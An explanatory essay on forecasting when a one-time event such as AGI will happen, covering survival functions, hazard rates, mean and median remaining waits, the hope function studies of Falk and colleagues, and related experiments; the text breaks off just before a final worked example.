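# Forecasting when a one-time event will happen, and how the expected wait changes while it does not

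## What a forecast of a waiting time has to say

A waiting time is the time from a stated starting point until an event happens. People can estimate many waiting times from records. For example, engineers run a thousand light bulbs until they fail, and doctors follow patients for years after a diagnosis. No such records exist for events that can happen only once and have not happened yet, such as the end of the human species or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at almost all cognitive work. Forecasters still spread probability over the possible dates of such events, and they revise that spread as years pass without the event. The expected remaining wait may then get longer, get shorter or stay the same, depending largely on how they spread the probability at the start.

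A smaller case has much the same structure. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students in Massachusetts to imagine a tourist who reaches a bus stop at 11:30 in the evening. Buses in the city run every half hour, but only 60% of the routes still operate this late, and the stop has no timetable. If this bus is still running, it is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute slots before midnight. After five minutes without a bus, the tourist has some reason to think that it is close, but also that it has stopped for the night.

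The tourist knows what share of routes run late, but nobody has a list of civilisations that tried to build AGI and how long each took.

### Belief in place of frequency

Finite frequentism defines the probability of heads on a coin as the share of its actual tosses that came up heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the problem this definition has with short records. If someone tosses a coin only once, the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, whatever the coin's bias, and if nobody ever tosses it, there is no frequency. AGI likewise has no past trials to count. Some frequentists instead define probability as the frequency that would emerge over an endless run of trials. For AGI, that would mean rerunning human history endlessly, and it is hard to see what would determine the result.

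In 1847, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan offered another reading, that a degree of probability is, or ought to be, a degree of belief. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti later tied belief to betting. Someone believes in an event to degree p if p is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. This definition applies even to an event that can happen only once.

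The probabilities in a forecast have to fit together. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a new railway line will open in 2027 and a 32% chance that it will open in 2028, but only a 45% chance that it will open in either year. A bettor sells her the two single-year bets, for 20p and 32p, and buys from her, for 45p, a bet on the two years together. Each bet pays £1 if the line opens in the period it covers. Whenever the line opens, if it ever does, the payouts cancel and she loses 7p. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The usual argument is that rational beliefs should not expose anyone to a Dutch book, and that beliefs avoid this by obeying the rules of probability.

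Bets are an awkward way to measure beliefs about some events, because the event itself would make the payout worthless. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The usual solution is to ask what price a person considers fair for a bet, whether or not they would place it.

Consistency is also a weak requirement. It rules out the 45% above, given the other two numbers, but it allows a forecaster to put 99% on 2027 for no reason. Most of the difficulty in forecasting when a one-time event will happen is in finding starting probabilities that there is some reason to trust.

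### One forecast in a table

Suppose the forecaster corrects her numbers and, on 1 January 2027, gives the yearly probabilities in the second column below, which are invented for this example. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the line can open only on the last day of a year and is certain to open by the end of 2032.

| Year | Probability of opening that year | Survival function at year's end | Hazard rate for the year | Probability after 2027 passes without an opening |
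|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2028 | 32% | 48% | 40% | 40% |
| 2029 | 16% | 32% | 33% | 20% |
| 2030 | 12% | 20% | 37.5% | 15% |
| 2031 | 8% | 12% | 40% | 10% |
| 2032 | 12% | 0% | 100% | 15% |

The survival function, written S(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. It starts at 100% and falls each year by the probability that the event happens in that year. The name comes from medicine. *Survival Analysis Part I* (2003) defines S(t) as the probability that a patient survives from a starting point, such as a cancer diagnosis, until a later time t.

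The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened before. The forecaster gives a 16% chance that the line opens in 2029 and a 48% chance that it is still closed when that year begins, so the hazard rate for 2029 is 16/48, or 33%. A hazard rate is easy to confuse with the plain probability for the same year, but the two can differ widely. For 2032 the plain probability is only 12%, because the line will probably have opened before then, while the hazard rate is 100%, because the forecast includes no later year.

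The mean waiting time weights each possible wait by its probability: 0.20×1 + 0.32×2 + 0.16×3 + 0.12×4 + 0.08×5 + 0.12×6 = 2.92 years. The median is the time at which the probability that the event has happened reaches one half. That probability is 20% at the end of 2027 and 52% at the end of 2028, so the median is 2 years. Other percentiles are found the same way with different cut-offs. The 10th percentile is 1 year and the 90th is 6 years, since the probability passes 90% only in 2032. The mean is nearly a year longer than the median because a few late dates raise it.

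### After a year without the event

On 1 January 2028 the line is still closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides the revision that follows into two steps, zeroing and rescaling. The forecaster strikes out every possibility that the new evidence excludes, here the 20% for 2027. The remaining entries add up to 80%, so she divides each of them by 0.8 to bring the total back to 100%, which gives the last column of the table. Her probabilities before the revision are the prior and those after it are the posterior. If T is the waiting time, the rule for a later year k is

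P(T = k, given T > t) = P(T = k) / S(t).

Rescaling preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining years. The forecaster thought 2028 twice as likely as 2029 before, and she still does. The hazard rates for later years also stay the same, since each is already conditional on the line not having opened before that year. This holds only if she has learned nothing except that the line did not open this year. If she has also read that the contractor went bankrupt, she must take that into account, and the ratios will change.

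The revision affects the expected date and the remaining time differently. The expected date is the calendar date at the mean or median of the forecast. The remaining time runs from now until the event, given that it has not happened yet.

| | On 1 January 2027 | On 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | end of 2028 | end of 2029 |
| Median remaining time | 2 years | 2 years |
| Mean date | early December 2029 | late May 2030 |
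| Mean remaining time | 2.92 years | 2.40 years |

"The forecast moved back" may mean that the forecast date is now later or that the remaining wait is now longer. On both measures, the date is later but the wait is not longer. When a year passes without the opening, the mean date can only move later, because the earliest outcomes drop out of the average. The remaining wait grows only if the date moves by more than the time that has passed.

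People who judge AI forecasts sometimes confuse the two. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a forum post, was suspicious of forecasts by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. According to the commenter, Amodei said on a podcast that something much like AGI was two to three years away, and gave the same estimate a year and eight months later. But the railway forecaster's median behaves the same way over 2027, though she has made no mistake and received no surprising news. An unchanged remaining time is compatible with honest updating, at least for a while. We would need Amodei's full distribution to tell whether his case is like hers, and the commenter's report of "two to three years" doesn't give even a mean or a median.

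### The chance that it never happens

Governments sometimes cancel railway lines, so suppose the forecaster gives a 10% chance that this one never opens and cuts her original probabilities for each year by a tenth to make room. Her mean waiting time is now infinite. Replacing "never" with a large number of years does not help, because the mean then depends almost entirely on the number chosen. It is about 103 years if "never" counts as a thousand years, and about 100,000 if it counts as a million.

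The survival function S also shows why the mean wait is infinite when the event might never happen. In the yearly table, the mean equals the sum of S at the start of each year: 1 + 0.80 + 0.48 + 0.32 + 0.20 + 0.12 = 2.92. If there is a 10% chance that the event never happens, S never falls below 0.10, so every future year adds at least a tenth of a year and the sum grows without limit.

Standard survival analysis usually assumes that the event eventually happens to every subject, which is reasonable for deaths. *Statistical approaches to identifying significant differences in predictive performance*, a paper on survival models, gives this assumption as a basic property of S(t), which must fall to zero over time. The same paper links survival to hazard with the formula S(t) = e^(−Λ(t)), where Λ(t) is the total hazard accumulated up to time t. Λ(t) must therefore grow without limit if the event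 is certain to happen. With a 10% chance that the event never happens, the hazard over the whole of the future adds up to only about 2.3.

In *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (LessWrong, April 2026), Koby Lewis notes that a catastrophe or an indefinite ban on development could prevent AGI from ever arriving. Anyone who gives such outcomes any probability has no finite mean waiting time to report, so Lewis asks what people mean by a "two-year timeline". They could mean the conditional mean, which averages only the cases in which AGI does arrive, or they could mean the median or some other percentile. Lewis guesses that most people intend the median, because the forecasting site Metaculus, the prediction market Manifold, the research group Epoch AI and a large survey of AI researchers all report medians. This is decent evidence about people who publish forecasts, but weaker evidence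 about people in casual conversation. Lewis allows that some of them may have no particular measure in mind, and one commenter on the post usually thinks of the mode, the single most likely date.

For the railway, the conditional mean is 2.92 years whether the chance of cancellation is 10% or 90%, so a forecast that gives only this mean leaves out the possibility that matters most. The median changes with the chance of cancellation. When that chance is 10%, the running total of probability reaches only 46.8% by the end of 2028, and the median moves to the end of 2029. If the chance that the event never happens exceeds one half, there is no median date. Lewis suggests naming the measure used and, when the chance that the event never happens is not negligible, stating that chance beside it.

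The same forecast can give different waiting times depending on whether it is summarised by its mode, median or mean. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The mode is 2028, though Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and the median is 2030. When Ord's essay appeared in March 2026, the mode was two years away and the median four. Kokotajlo also gives a 10% chance of arrival within a year and a 10% chance of a wait of more than 25 years. Provided such AI is certain to come at some point, the mean would be at least four and a half years, even if every arrival were as early as those percentiles and the median permit. Ord would rather forecasters gave the whole range, and he thinks almost anyone who hears "four years"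 will take it to mean between three and five.

### Saying what the event is

Everybody can agree on the day a railway line opens, but AGI may not arrive on a clear date. Ord compares it to hikers climbing a mountain that rises through clouds. They notice a faint haze, which gradually thickens and later thins. Eventually they agree that they are above the clouds, but nobody can name the moment they went in. The idea of the cloud was still useful because it led them to rope themselves together, though it became less useful as they got closer, and was least useful in the haze.

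Ord compares AGI to being in a cloud and superintelligence to being above it, and he thinks we have already reached the cloud's hazy edge. In February 2026 *Nature* published a piece arguing that the best current systems already count as AGI. Ord uses a stricter standard but accepts that the matter is open to debate.

Two forecasts with the same label may therefore be about different events. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median is 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar work. Ord's median of 2038 is for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. Patel and Ord could share every belief about AI and still give these two dates, so the six-year gap doesn't measure how much they disagree. In a later interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on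 where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord includes using the same words to forecast different things among the fourteen mistakes he meets most often.

Fixing the definition removes that confusion, but forecasters may still disagree widely. In *AI Timelines* (2023), a debate, three forecasters estimated when AI would be able to automate 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Ajeya Cotra's was 13 and Ege Erdil's was 40. Because all three were forecasting the same event, those gaps show how much they disagreed about its timing.

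A sharp definition can make a forecast less useful, though, because the date at which AI can do the last few of those jobs may depend on some unusually difficult kind of remote work that has little to do with why anyone wanted the forecast. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* replaces the single threshold with a range of them. It calls a system a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, the system beats most human experts who have time t for the task. A one-second AGI would have to beat people at tasks such as recognising objects in images and answering trivia questions, and longer times add harder tasks. Each value of t has its own waiting time and survival function, so a forecaster can be confident about one and quite unsure about another.

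Vagueness also makes updating harder. The railway forecaster could rule out 2027 because anyone could see that no trains were running. To rule out 2026 for AGI, a forecaster first has to decide whether it arrived that year, and two people who began the year with the same prior may disagree.

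## When the remaining time grows, shrinks or stays the same

As with the railway line, a year without the event can never move the mean date earlier, nor the median or any other percentile, as long as everyone can tell whether the event has happened. *Mean Residual Life* (Guess and Proschan, 1985), a survey of the mean remaining time and its uses, lists the result for the mean as one of the conditions that any mean remaining time must meet. The time already passed plus the mean remaining time never falls. So if a forecaster moves her expected date earlier, she must have a reason other than that the event hasn't happened yet.

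The remaining time can shrink or grow, depending on how far the expected date moves. If the date moves four months later over the course of a year, the wait shrinks by eight months, but if it moves three years later, the wait grows by two years.

### The condition for the mean

Write m(t) for the mean remaining time after t years without the event, and h(t) for the hazard rate at that point. Now let a short period d go by. The event happens during that period with probability h(t)d, and the wait is then over. Otherwise a mean wait of m(t + d) is still to come. The mean wait at time t is therefore, very nearly,

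m(t) = d + (1 − h(t)d) × m(t + d).

Solving this for m(t + d) and letting d become very small gives the rate at which the mean remaining time changes:

m′(t) = h(t)m(t) − 1.

In the formula m′(t) = h(t)m(t) − 1, the −1 is the time that passes. The product h(t)m(t) is the speed at which the mean date moves, in years per year. This product is never negative, so the mean date never moves earlier. The wait grows only when the product exceeds 1. Gupta and Bradley, in *On Representing the Mean Residual Life in Terms of the Failure Rate*, derive the same formula by defining m(t) as the area under the survival function S from t onwards, divided by S(t).

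The railway forecaster began 2027 with a mean wait of 2.92 years and a hazard rate of 20% for the year. The product of the two is 0.58, which is below 1, so her mean wait shrank to 2.40 years when the year passed without an opening. For 2028 the hazard rate is 40% and the product is 0.96. If that year also passes without an opening, her mean wait will fall only slightly, to 2.33 years.

The mean wait can grow, as it does for a hypothetical line that will open in one year, or in 21 years if a court blocks it. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the mean wait is 11 years, and the product of the chance of opening in the first year and the mean wait is 0.5 × 11 = 5.5. If the first year ends without an opening, the mean date moves from year 11 to year 21, and the mean remaining time rises from 11 years to 20.

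If today's hazard rate h(t) lasted forever, the mean wait would be 1/h(t). The forecaster's mean wait, m(t), grows when she expects lower rates later that make it longer than 1/h(t). If the hazard rate falls throughout, the mean wait grows throughout, and if the rate rises throughout, the mean wait shrinks. If the rate rises for a while and then falls, whether the mean wait grows or shrinks depends on all future rates. A small chance of a very late date can make it grow even if the rate will rise for the next few years.

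### The condition for the median

Let M(t) be the median remaining time. The median date, t + M(t), is the point beyond which half of the remaining probability lies. During a short period d without the event, the remaining probability shrinks by the fraction h(t)d. The part beyond the median date has to shrink by the same fraction if it is still to be half. Moving the median date later by a small amount x cuts that part by the fraction h(t + M)x. Setting the two fractions equal gives x = d × h(t)/h(t + M), so

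M′(t) = h(t)/h(t + M(t)) − 1.

The median remaining time grows only if the hazard rate is higher now than it will be at the median date. If the rate is 6% a year now and 4% at the median date, the median date moves later by a year and a half per year, so the median remaining time grows by six months per year. The same calculation works for the 10th or 90th percentile, using the hazard rate at that percentile's date. *On the Behaviors of the Percentile Residual Life for Components* also uses the hazard rate to determine the shape of percentile residual life functions, which give these remaining times.

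This condition depends on only two hazard rates, so the median is much less sensitive than the mean to what the forecaster believes about the distant future. For the same reason, the median and mean can move in opposite directions.

### Four shapes

The table gives the mean remaining time, followed by the median, for four forecasts. All figures are in years and apply if the event has not happened yet.

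| Shape of the forecast | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 30 years | 15 / 15 | 10 / 10 | 5 / 5 | impossible |
| Exponential, hazard rate 5% a year | 20 / 13.9 | 20 / 13.9 | 20 / 13.9 | 20 / 13.9 |
| Pareto, exponent 2, shortest wait 1 year | 2 / 1.4 | 10 / 4.1 | 20 / 8.3 | 40 / 16.6 |
| Log-normal, median 20 years | 27.5 / 20 | 22.5 / 14.3 | 23.4 / 14.3 | 27.5 / 16.6 |

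**Uniform.** The event is certain to happen within 30 years, and no moment is more likely than another. The hazard rate starts at 1/30, or 3.3% a year, and reaches 5% after ten years without the event, because the remaining probability is then spread over only 20 years. The product h(t)m(t) is always one half, so each year without the event moves the mean date half a year later. After ten such years, the mean date has moved from year 15 to year 20, and the mean wait has fallen from 15 years to 10.

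Someone who arrives at a bus stop without a timetable, when a bus is sure to come every half hour, is in the same position, with minutes in place of years. Other waits shrink because something is building up to the event. Guess and Proschan use a shrinking mean remaining time to model wear in machines. The expected remaining time also shrinks for adult humans, which Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, attributes to a hazard rate that rises exponentially in later life.

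With an **exponential** distribution, the hazard rate never changes. At 5% a year, the mean remaining wait is always 1/0.05 = 20 years, so the hazard rate times the mean wait is exactly 1, and the expected date moves a year later for every year that passes without the event. A radioactive atom follows this pattern because its age doesn't affect its chance of decaying in the next minute. Forecasting an invention this way assumes that the work done so far has brought it no closer, and that the lack of success so far is no sign that it is hard.

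**Pareto.** The survival function is S(t) = (t₀/t)^α, where t₀ is the shortest possible wait and the exponent α sets how quickly the probability of long waits falls. The hazard rate is α/t, so it halves whenever the time passed doubles. If α is greater than 1, the mean remaining time is t/(α − 1). With α = 2, the mean remaining time equals the time already passed, and the mean date moves two years later for each year that passes without the event.

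This is one form of the Lindy effect, the tendency of the remaining time to grow with the time already passed. Ord quotes the writer Nassim Taleb, who expects a book that has been in print for 40 years to stay in print for another 40, and for 50 more if it survives another decade. In those ten years, the expected end of its run moves from year 80 to year 100. Some writers define the effect by the median remaining time instead of the mean. The median equals the time passed only when α = 1, and the mean is then infinite. Ord points out that the mean and the median cannot both equal the time passed, so anyone who relies on the effect has to choose between them.

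Several processes make the expected wait grow, though not always in exact proportion to the time passed. An institution may learn from the shocks it survives. The weak members of a group may also fail early and leave the strong ones, so a book's long survival is evidence that people keep wanting to read it. Guess and Proschan give integrated circuits as a case where the failure rate falls with age, which is a reason to run new ones for a while before relying on them. Ord describes another process, in which a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random and the thing fails when its robustness hits a floor. In the long run, the median remaining time is three times the time passed. Uncertainty about a constant hazard rate can also make the expected wait grow, even when the object does not change.

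In a **log-normal** forecast, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. This shape tends to arise when many independent factors multiply, as they might in a project where each difficulty lengthens the whole job by some percentage. The example has a median of 20 years, and the natural logarithm of the wait has a standard deviation of 0.8. The hazard rate starts at zero because nobody finishes such a project immediately. It peaks at about 5% a year around year 20, then slowly declines.

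The mean wait falls from 27.5 years to about 22.5 in year 11, then grows, returning to its starting value by year 40. It starts growing nine years before the hazard rate peaks because it also depends on the lower rates of later decades. The median wait keeps falling until about year 15, when it is 14.1 years. Between years 11 and 15, a forecaster with one set of beliefs could therefore truthfully report that the wait was growing, using the mean, or shrinking, using the median.

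Guess and Proschan reproduce data in which the average remaining time falls and then grows. The data come from T. Bjerkedal, who in 1960 published the survival times of 72 guinea pigs he had injected with tuberculosis bacteria. From the start, the animals lived 142 days on average. Those still alive after 79 days lived another 79 days on average, but those alive after 249 days lived another 208. Perhaps the survivors had resisted the infection better from the start. Only six animals were left by day 249, though, so the exact size of the increase is unreliable.

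The remaining wait can also grow at first and shrink later. Guess and Proschan suggest that an employee of four years will probably stay for more additional time than one who joined two months ago, until age and retirement shorten the wait. Where many infants die, human life follows the same pattern, since a child who survives infancy can expect more years ahead than a newborn.

### Whether people recognise the shapes

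Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, tested whether people's guesses about how much longer something will last suit the kind of thing it is. Two groups of undergraduates, one of 208 and one of 142, each made predictions in five domains. A question might describe a cake that had been in the oven for 35 minutes, or a member of the US House of Representatives who had served for 15 years, and ask for the total time. In each domain, each student saw one of five starting values, chosen at random.

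Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected real records for most domains, including the takings of 5,302 films and the reigns of 126 pharaohs, and calculated the best prediction from them. They ruled out totals smaller than the amount so far, as the railway forecaster ruled out 2027, but they also assumed that the student had come across the case at a random point. The chance of catching a 40-year reign in its eleventh year is 1 in 40, against 1 in 20 for a 20-year reign, so they halved the longer reign's weight relative to the shorter one's. Their prediction was the median of the reweighted distribution. The railway forecaster doesn't need to reweight, because she has been watching since a fixed starting date.

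| Domain | Shape of the records | Best prediction of the total | Students' median answers, according to Griffiths and Tenenbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifespans, film running times | Roughly a bell curve | Near the average at first, later just above the present value | Indistinguishable from the best prediction |
| Film takings, poem lengths | Roughly a power law | A fixed multiple of the present value, about 1.5 for films | Indistinguishable |
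| Terms in the House of Representatives | Roughly an Erlang distribution, which has an exponential tail | The present value plus a constant | Indistinguishable |
| Pharaohs' reigns | Roughly an Erlang distribution | The present value plus about 6.5 years | Right form, but too high |
| Cake baking times | Irregular | No simple rule | Close |

The students varied their rule with the quantity they were predicting. The remaining time they predicted shrank with age for lifespans and stayed about the same for terms in the House, while the remaining takings they predicted for films grew in proportion to the takings so far. Gott's rule for predicting from age alone amounts to doubling the present value, which would have an 18-year-old man dying at 36.

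Such a guess can go wrong, as it did for the reigns of pharaohs. In a follow-up, 35 undergraduates were asked how long a pharaoh typically reigned, and their median answer was 30 years, nearly twice what the records imply. Someone who believed this should predict that a reign will last about 12.4 years more than it already has, which fits the predictions in the original study well. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that the students reasoned from modern monarchs, and so had the right shape for the distribution of reigns but overestimated its scale.

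Griffiths and Tenenbaum could not test the students' answers in two other domains. The true distribution of time spent on hold to a telephone box office is in dispute, so they fitted a curve to the answers instead. The best fit was a power law under which the remaining wait is about a third of the time already spent on hold. They dropped the marriage questions because 52% of the students answered that the marriage would last "forever", which left no median to compare.

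Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, object that Griffiths and Tenenbaum judged their model's fit from a graph of total lengths. Anyone told that a line is the 32nd in a poem can predict that the poem has at least 32 lines, but the hard part is guessing how many are left. When Marcus and Davis plotted the remaining lines instead, the model still had some predictive value but fit clearly less well. Forecasts of dates have the same weakness, since an expected date moves later as time passes even if the forecaster has little idea how long is left.

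They also reject the assumption that people come across a case at a random point. In an online collection of favourite passages, most came from the beginning or end of a poem, and last lines were about twice as common as first lines. Films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million of its final $533 million in its first three days, so hardly anyone could have heard of it when it had taken only $10 million. A model that allowed for this would predict lower totals, which would make the students' answers about films too high. Griffiths and Tenenbaum helped write a reply, *Relevant and Robust* (Goodman, Frank and colleagues, 2015), but the wider dispute is about whether the mind works by probabilistic inference. The experiment is fairly good evidence that groups of people distinguish between these shapes, and weaker evidence that they estimate the remaining time accurately.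 It does not show how one person's estimate changes during a wait, because each student gave only one answer in each domain.

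## Waiting for something that may never come

The tourist at the bus stop has a harder problem than someone watching a cake bake, because the bus may not come at all. Falk and colleagues asked students to estimate the tourist's chances at 11:35, 11:45 and 11:55 if no bus had come by then. They also wrote a version about a search. An assistant usually puts letters in a desk with eight drawers, but 20% of the time he leaves them somewhere else. If a letter is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any drawer. A woman looking for an important letter opens the drawers one by one, and the students estimated her chances of finding it after one, four and seven empty drawers.

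In both problems, success can come only in a limited number of places or periods. Each failure makes eventual success less likely but success on the next try more likely.

### Why the two chances move in opposite directions

Let n be the number of places, L the starting probability that the letter is in one of them, and i the number of places already searched without success. At the start, each place has probability L/n. The first i tries can fail for two reasons. Either the letter is in one of the n − i places still to come, which has probability (n − i)L/n, or it is in none of the n places, which has probability 1 − L. Together these come to (n − iL)/n. Dividing by that total, as the railway forecaster divided by 0.8, gives

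chance of eventual success = (n − i)L / (n − iL),

chance on the next try = L / (n − iL).

| | Failures so far | Chance of eventual success | Chance on the next try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk (n = 8, L = 0.8) | 0 | 80% | 10% |
| | 1 | 78% | 11% |
| | 4 | 67% | 17% |
| | 7 | 33% | 33% |
| Bus (n = 6, L = 0.6) | 0 (11:30) | 60% | 10% |
| | 1 (11:35) | 56% | 11% |
| | 3 (11:45) | 43% | 14% |
| | 5 (11:55) | 20% | 20% |

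The 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere can be treated as two extra drawers that the searcher can't open. With the desk's eight drawers, that makes ten equally likely places. After four empty drawers, six places are left, four of them in the desk. The chance of eventually finding the letter is therefore 4/6, and the chance of finding it in the next drawer is 1/6. Each empty drawer rules out a place in the desk but neither of the two outside it, so the chance that the letter is in the desk keeps falling. Each remaining place, inside the desk or outside, becomes more likely.

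Falk and colleagues describe a geneticist whose dean had said he might telephone between 10 and 11 in the morning. The geneticist was using ether to put bottles of flies to sleep so he could examine them, and a call would give the flies time to wake up and escape. By half past ten he thought the dean was less likely to call at all, yet he was more nervous about starting each new bottle, and both reactions were correct.

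The chance that an event happens on the next try, given that it has not happened yet, is a hazard rate. Confusing it with the plain probability, as judged before the first try, can lead to bad decisions. In a novel by Graham Greene, six party guests take turns to pull crackers from a barrel. Five crackers contain large cheques, and the sixth may contain a bomb. One guest pushes to the front because she thinks the odds will never be so good again. If there is a 50% chance that the bomb is real, the first guest faces a risk of 1/12, and the last guest faces a risk of 1/7 if the first five crackers were harmless. The probability that the first five are harmless is 7/12, so before anyone pulls, the last guest's risk is 7/12 × 1/7 = 1/12, the same as for every other position in the queue.

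The chance on the next try rises only because failure uses up possibilities. Falk and colleagues also consider a professor so distracted that she forgets which drawers she has searched and picks one at random each time. If the letter is in the desk, she misses it i times in a row with probability (1 − 1/n)^i, so her chance of eventual success after i failures is

L(1 − 1/n)^i / (L(1 − 1/n)^i + 1 − L).

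Her chance of finding the letter on the next try is the chance that it is in the desk, divided by n. After seven failures, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 61%, and her chance on the next try from 10% to 7.6%. A wait follows the professor's pattern if the event either has a constant hazard rate or will never happen. A forecaster therefore needs some reason to think that quiet years have used something up before treating them as a sign that the event is close.

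### What the students answered

Falk and colleagues gave each of 61 students in Massachusetts (36 undergraduates and 25 high school seniors) one problem about the desk and one about the bus. One of the two problems asked about the chance of eventual success, and the other about the chance of success on the next try. One asked for numbers, and the other asked only whether the chance had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

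Of the 61 students, 35 judged that the chance of eventual success falls, and 27 judged that the chance of success on the next try rises. Only 12 got both directions right, and none gave a fully correct set of numbers. Noticing one change did not seem to help students notice the other. Of the 35 who saw that eventual success becomes less likely, 12 also saw that success on the next try becomes more likely, compared with 15 of the other 26.

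In two thirds of the answers, the student kept one of the two chances fixed. Some kept the chance that the letter was in the desk at 80% however many drawers were empty, which implies an 80% chance for the last drawer when all the others are empty. Others kept the chance for each drawer at 10% and subtracted 10 points from the total for every empty one. Their estimates of the chance of eventual success fell to 70%, 40% and 10% after one, four and seven empty drawers, but the right answers are 78%, 67% and 33%. A forecaster who made the first mistake would become far too confident that the event was about to happen, and one who made the second would lose hope too quickly.

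Falk and colleagues think many students took the probability to be a property of the desk, like its size or colour, when it describes what the searcher knows. One student wrote that the probability was 80%, "and that's it!" Others compared the drawers to a lottery or to the sex of successive babies. All the students had studied some statistics, where they would have learned that earlier coin tosses don't affect later ones, and some seem to have applied the same rule to the drawers.

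A student in Jerusalem who was not among the 61 solved both problems by treating the 20% as two extra places. Falk and colleagues used this idea to make an easier version, in which the desk has ten drawers, two of them locked, and the letter is certainly in one of the ten. In one survey, 18 of 54 students got the numbers right. In another, of the 109 students who answered both questions about the locked-drawer desk, 44% were right about eventual success and 67% about the next drawer.

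All 163 students then tried the bus problem, and none solved it. To use the same method, they would have had to imagine a bus that is certain to come between 11:30 and 12:20, and a tourist who gives up at midnight. Nothing in the story suggests those extra twenty minutes, whereas a drawing showed the locked drawers.

The difficulty also arises in problems with few steps. Teigen and Keren (2006), in *Waiting for the bus*, tried 16 versions of one such problem. A bus leaves early on 10% of days and is more than ten minutes late on another 10%. Fred arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it. Most people put his chance of still catching the bus at 10% or 90%. The answer is 50%, because his wait rules out the 80% of days on which the bus comes within those ten minutes, and the two remaining cases are equally likely.

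### When to give up

These were all written questions, and people may act more sensibly than they calculate. Deciding whether to keep trying also depends on both the probability and the time, effort or money each further try would take.

If every drawer takes the same effort to open, a searcher who had good reason to open the first has better reason to open the next, even though each empty drawer makes her more doubtful that the letter is in the desk. The chance that the letter is elsewhere rises from 20% to 67%, so looking elsewhere becomes more promising too. But the chance that it is in the next drawer rises by the same factor, so the empty drawers alone give her no reason to switch.

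Benkert and Letina (2025) carry this reasoning to an extreme in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*. Their researcher has an endless supply of possible projects, at most one of which leads to the innovation. Each is equally likely to be the right one, but their costs differ and have no upper limit, so she starts with the cheaper ones. Suppose she plans to stop at the project whose expected value just equals its cost. If every project up to that point fails, each remaining one becomes slightly more likely to be the right one, so the next is worth trying. The same thing happens wherever she plans to stop. If the search was worth starting, she should therefore never abandon it, even though the innovation may not exist. Her spending does fall toward zero over time.

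Benkert and Letina conclude that outsiders should hesitate to call a long search stubborn. Their result assumes that each failure rules out a project for good. Economists more often model a researcher who invests in a single project of unknown quality. Each failure makes her more pessimistic about her only project, and she stops after a finite time.

Waiting also takes time that a person could spend on other things. McGuire and Kable (2011), in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, tested whether people stop waiting when they should. They recruited 40 people in a New Jersey shopping mall and gave each ten minutes at a laptop. A yellow light came on, and the participant earned 15 cents when it went out after an unpredictable delay. At any moment the participant could take 1 cent instead and move on to a new light. Each new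 light came on after a two-second pause.

For half the participants, the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 seconds. For the other half, most delays were short but some were very long. A quarter of these delays lasted less than 0.8 seconds and half lasted less than 3.6, but a quarter lasted between 15.9 and 90. After 3.6 seconds of waiting, the median remaining delay had fallen from 6 seconds to 4.2 in the uniform group but risen from 3.6 to 12.3 in the long-tailed group.

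Suppose a participant always gives up after t seconds. Let p be the share of delays shorter than t, and τ their average length. The average earnings per second, in cents, are then

(15p + 1(1 − p)) / (τp + t(1 − p) + 2).

In the uniform group, a participant could earn the most, about $11.25 over the ten minutes, by never giving up. In the long-tailed group, a participant could earn at least that much by giving up after a fixed wait of between 1.4 and 3.4 seconds, but only about $6 by always waiting.

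The participants had to learn this by trying. In the uniform group they earned a median of $10.69, and 12 of the 20 came within a dollar of the best possible result. The long-tailed group earned a median of $7.29. McGuire and Kable also estimated how many of the first 11 seconds each participant was willing to wait. The median was 9.7 seconds in the uniform group and 3.3 in the long-tailed group, and the two groups began to separate within about the first minute. Several people in the long-tailed group kept waiting patiently, which reduced their earnings.

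In the long-tailed group, the best plan was to start waiting and then give up, since a light that was still on after a few seconds would probably stay on for many more. Psychologists often treat people who do this as lacking self-control. *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* applies the same reasoning about the remaining wait to the "marshmallow test", in which a child can have a small treat now or a better one by waiting for an adult to return. The paper also reports that in several familiar situations, the longer people have already waited, the longer they expect the remaining delay to be.

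The experiment is good evidence that people can match their patience to the distribution of waiting times when they have experienced the delay many times. Nobody can practise on an event that happens only once, so a forecaster has to choose a distribution beforehand.

### When "never" becomes "much later"

The imaginary bus, which is certain to come by 12:20, is as likely to arrive at any given time up to midnight as the real bus. But its mean waiting time is finite, while the real bus has no finite mean because it may not be running. A forecaster can get a finite mean wait for a one-time event in the same way, by moving the probability of "never" to distant dates.

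Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening within ten years, spread evenly over those years. She gives the other 40% to its happening after year 10, with a constant hazard rate of 1% a year from then on, which makes the average wait from year 10 another 100 years. She might hold this view of AGI if she thought the rapid growth in computing power could last only another decade. As long as the event doesn't happen and she learns nothing else, her forecast changes as follows.

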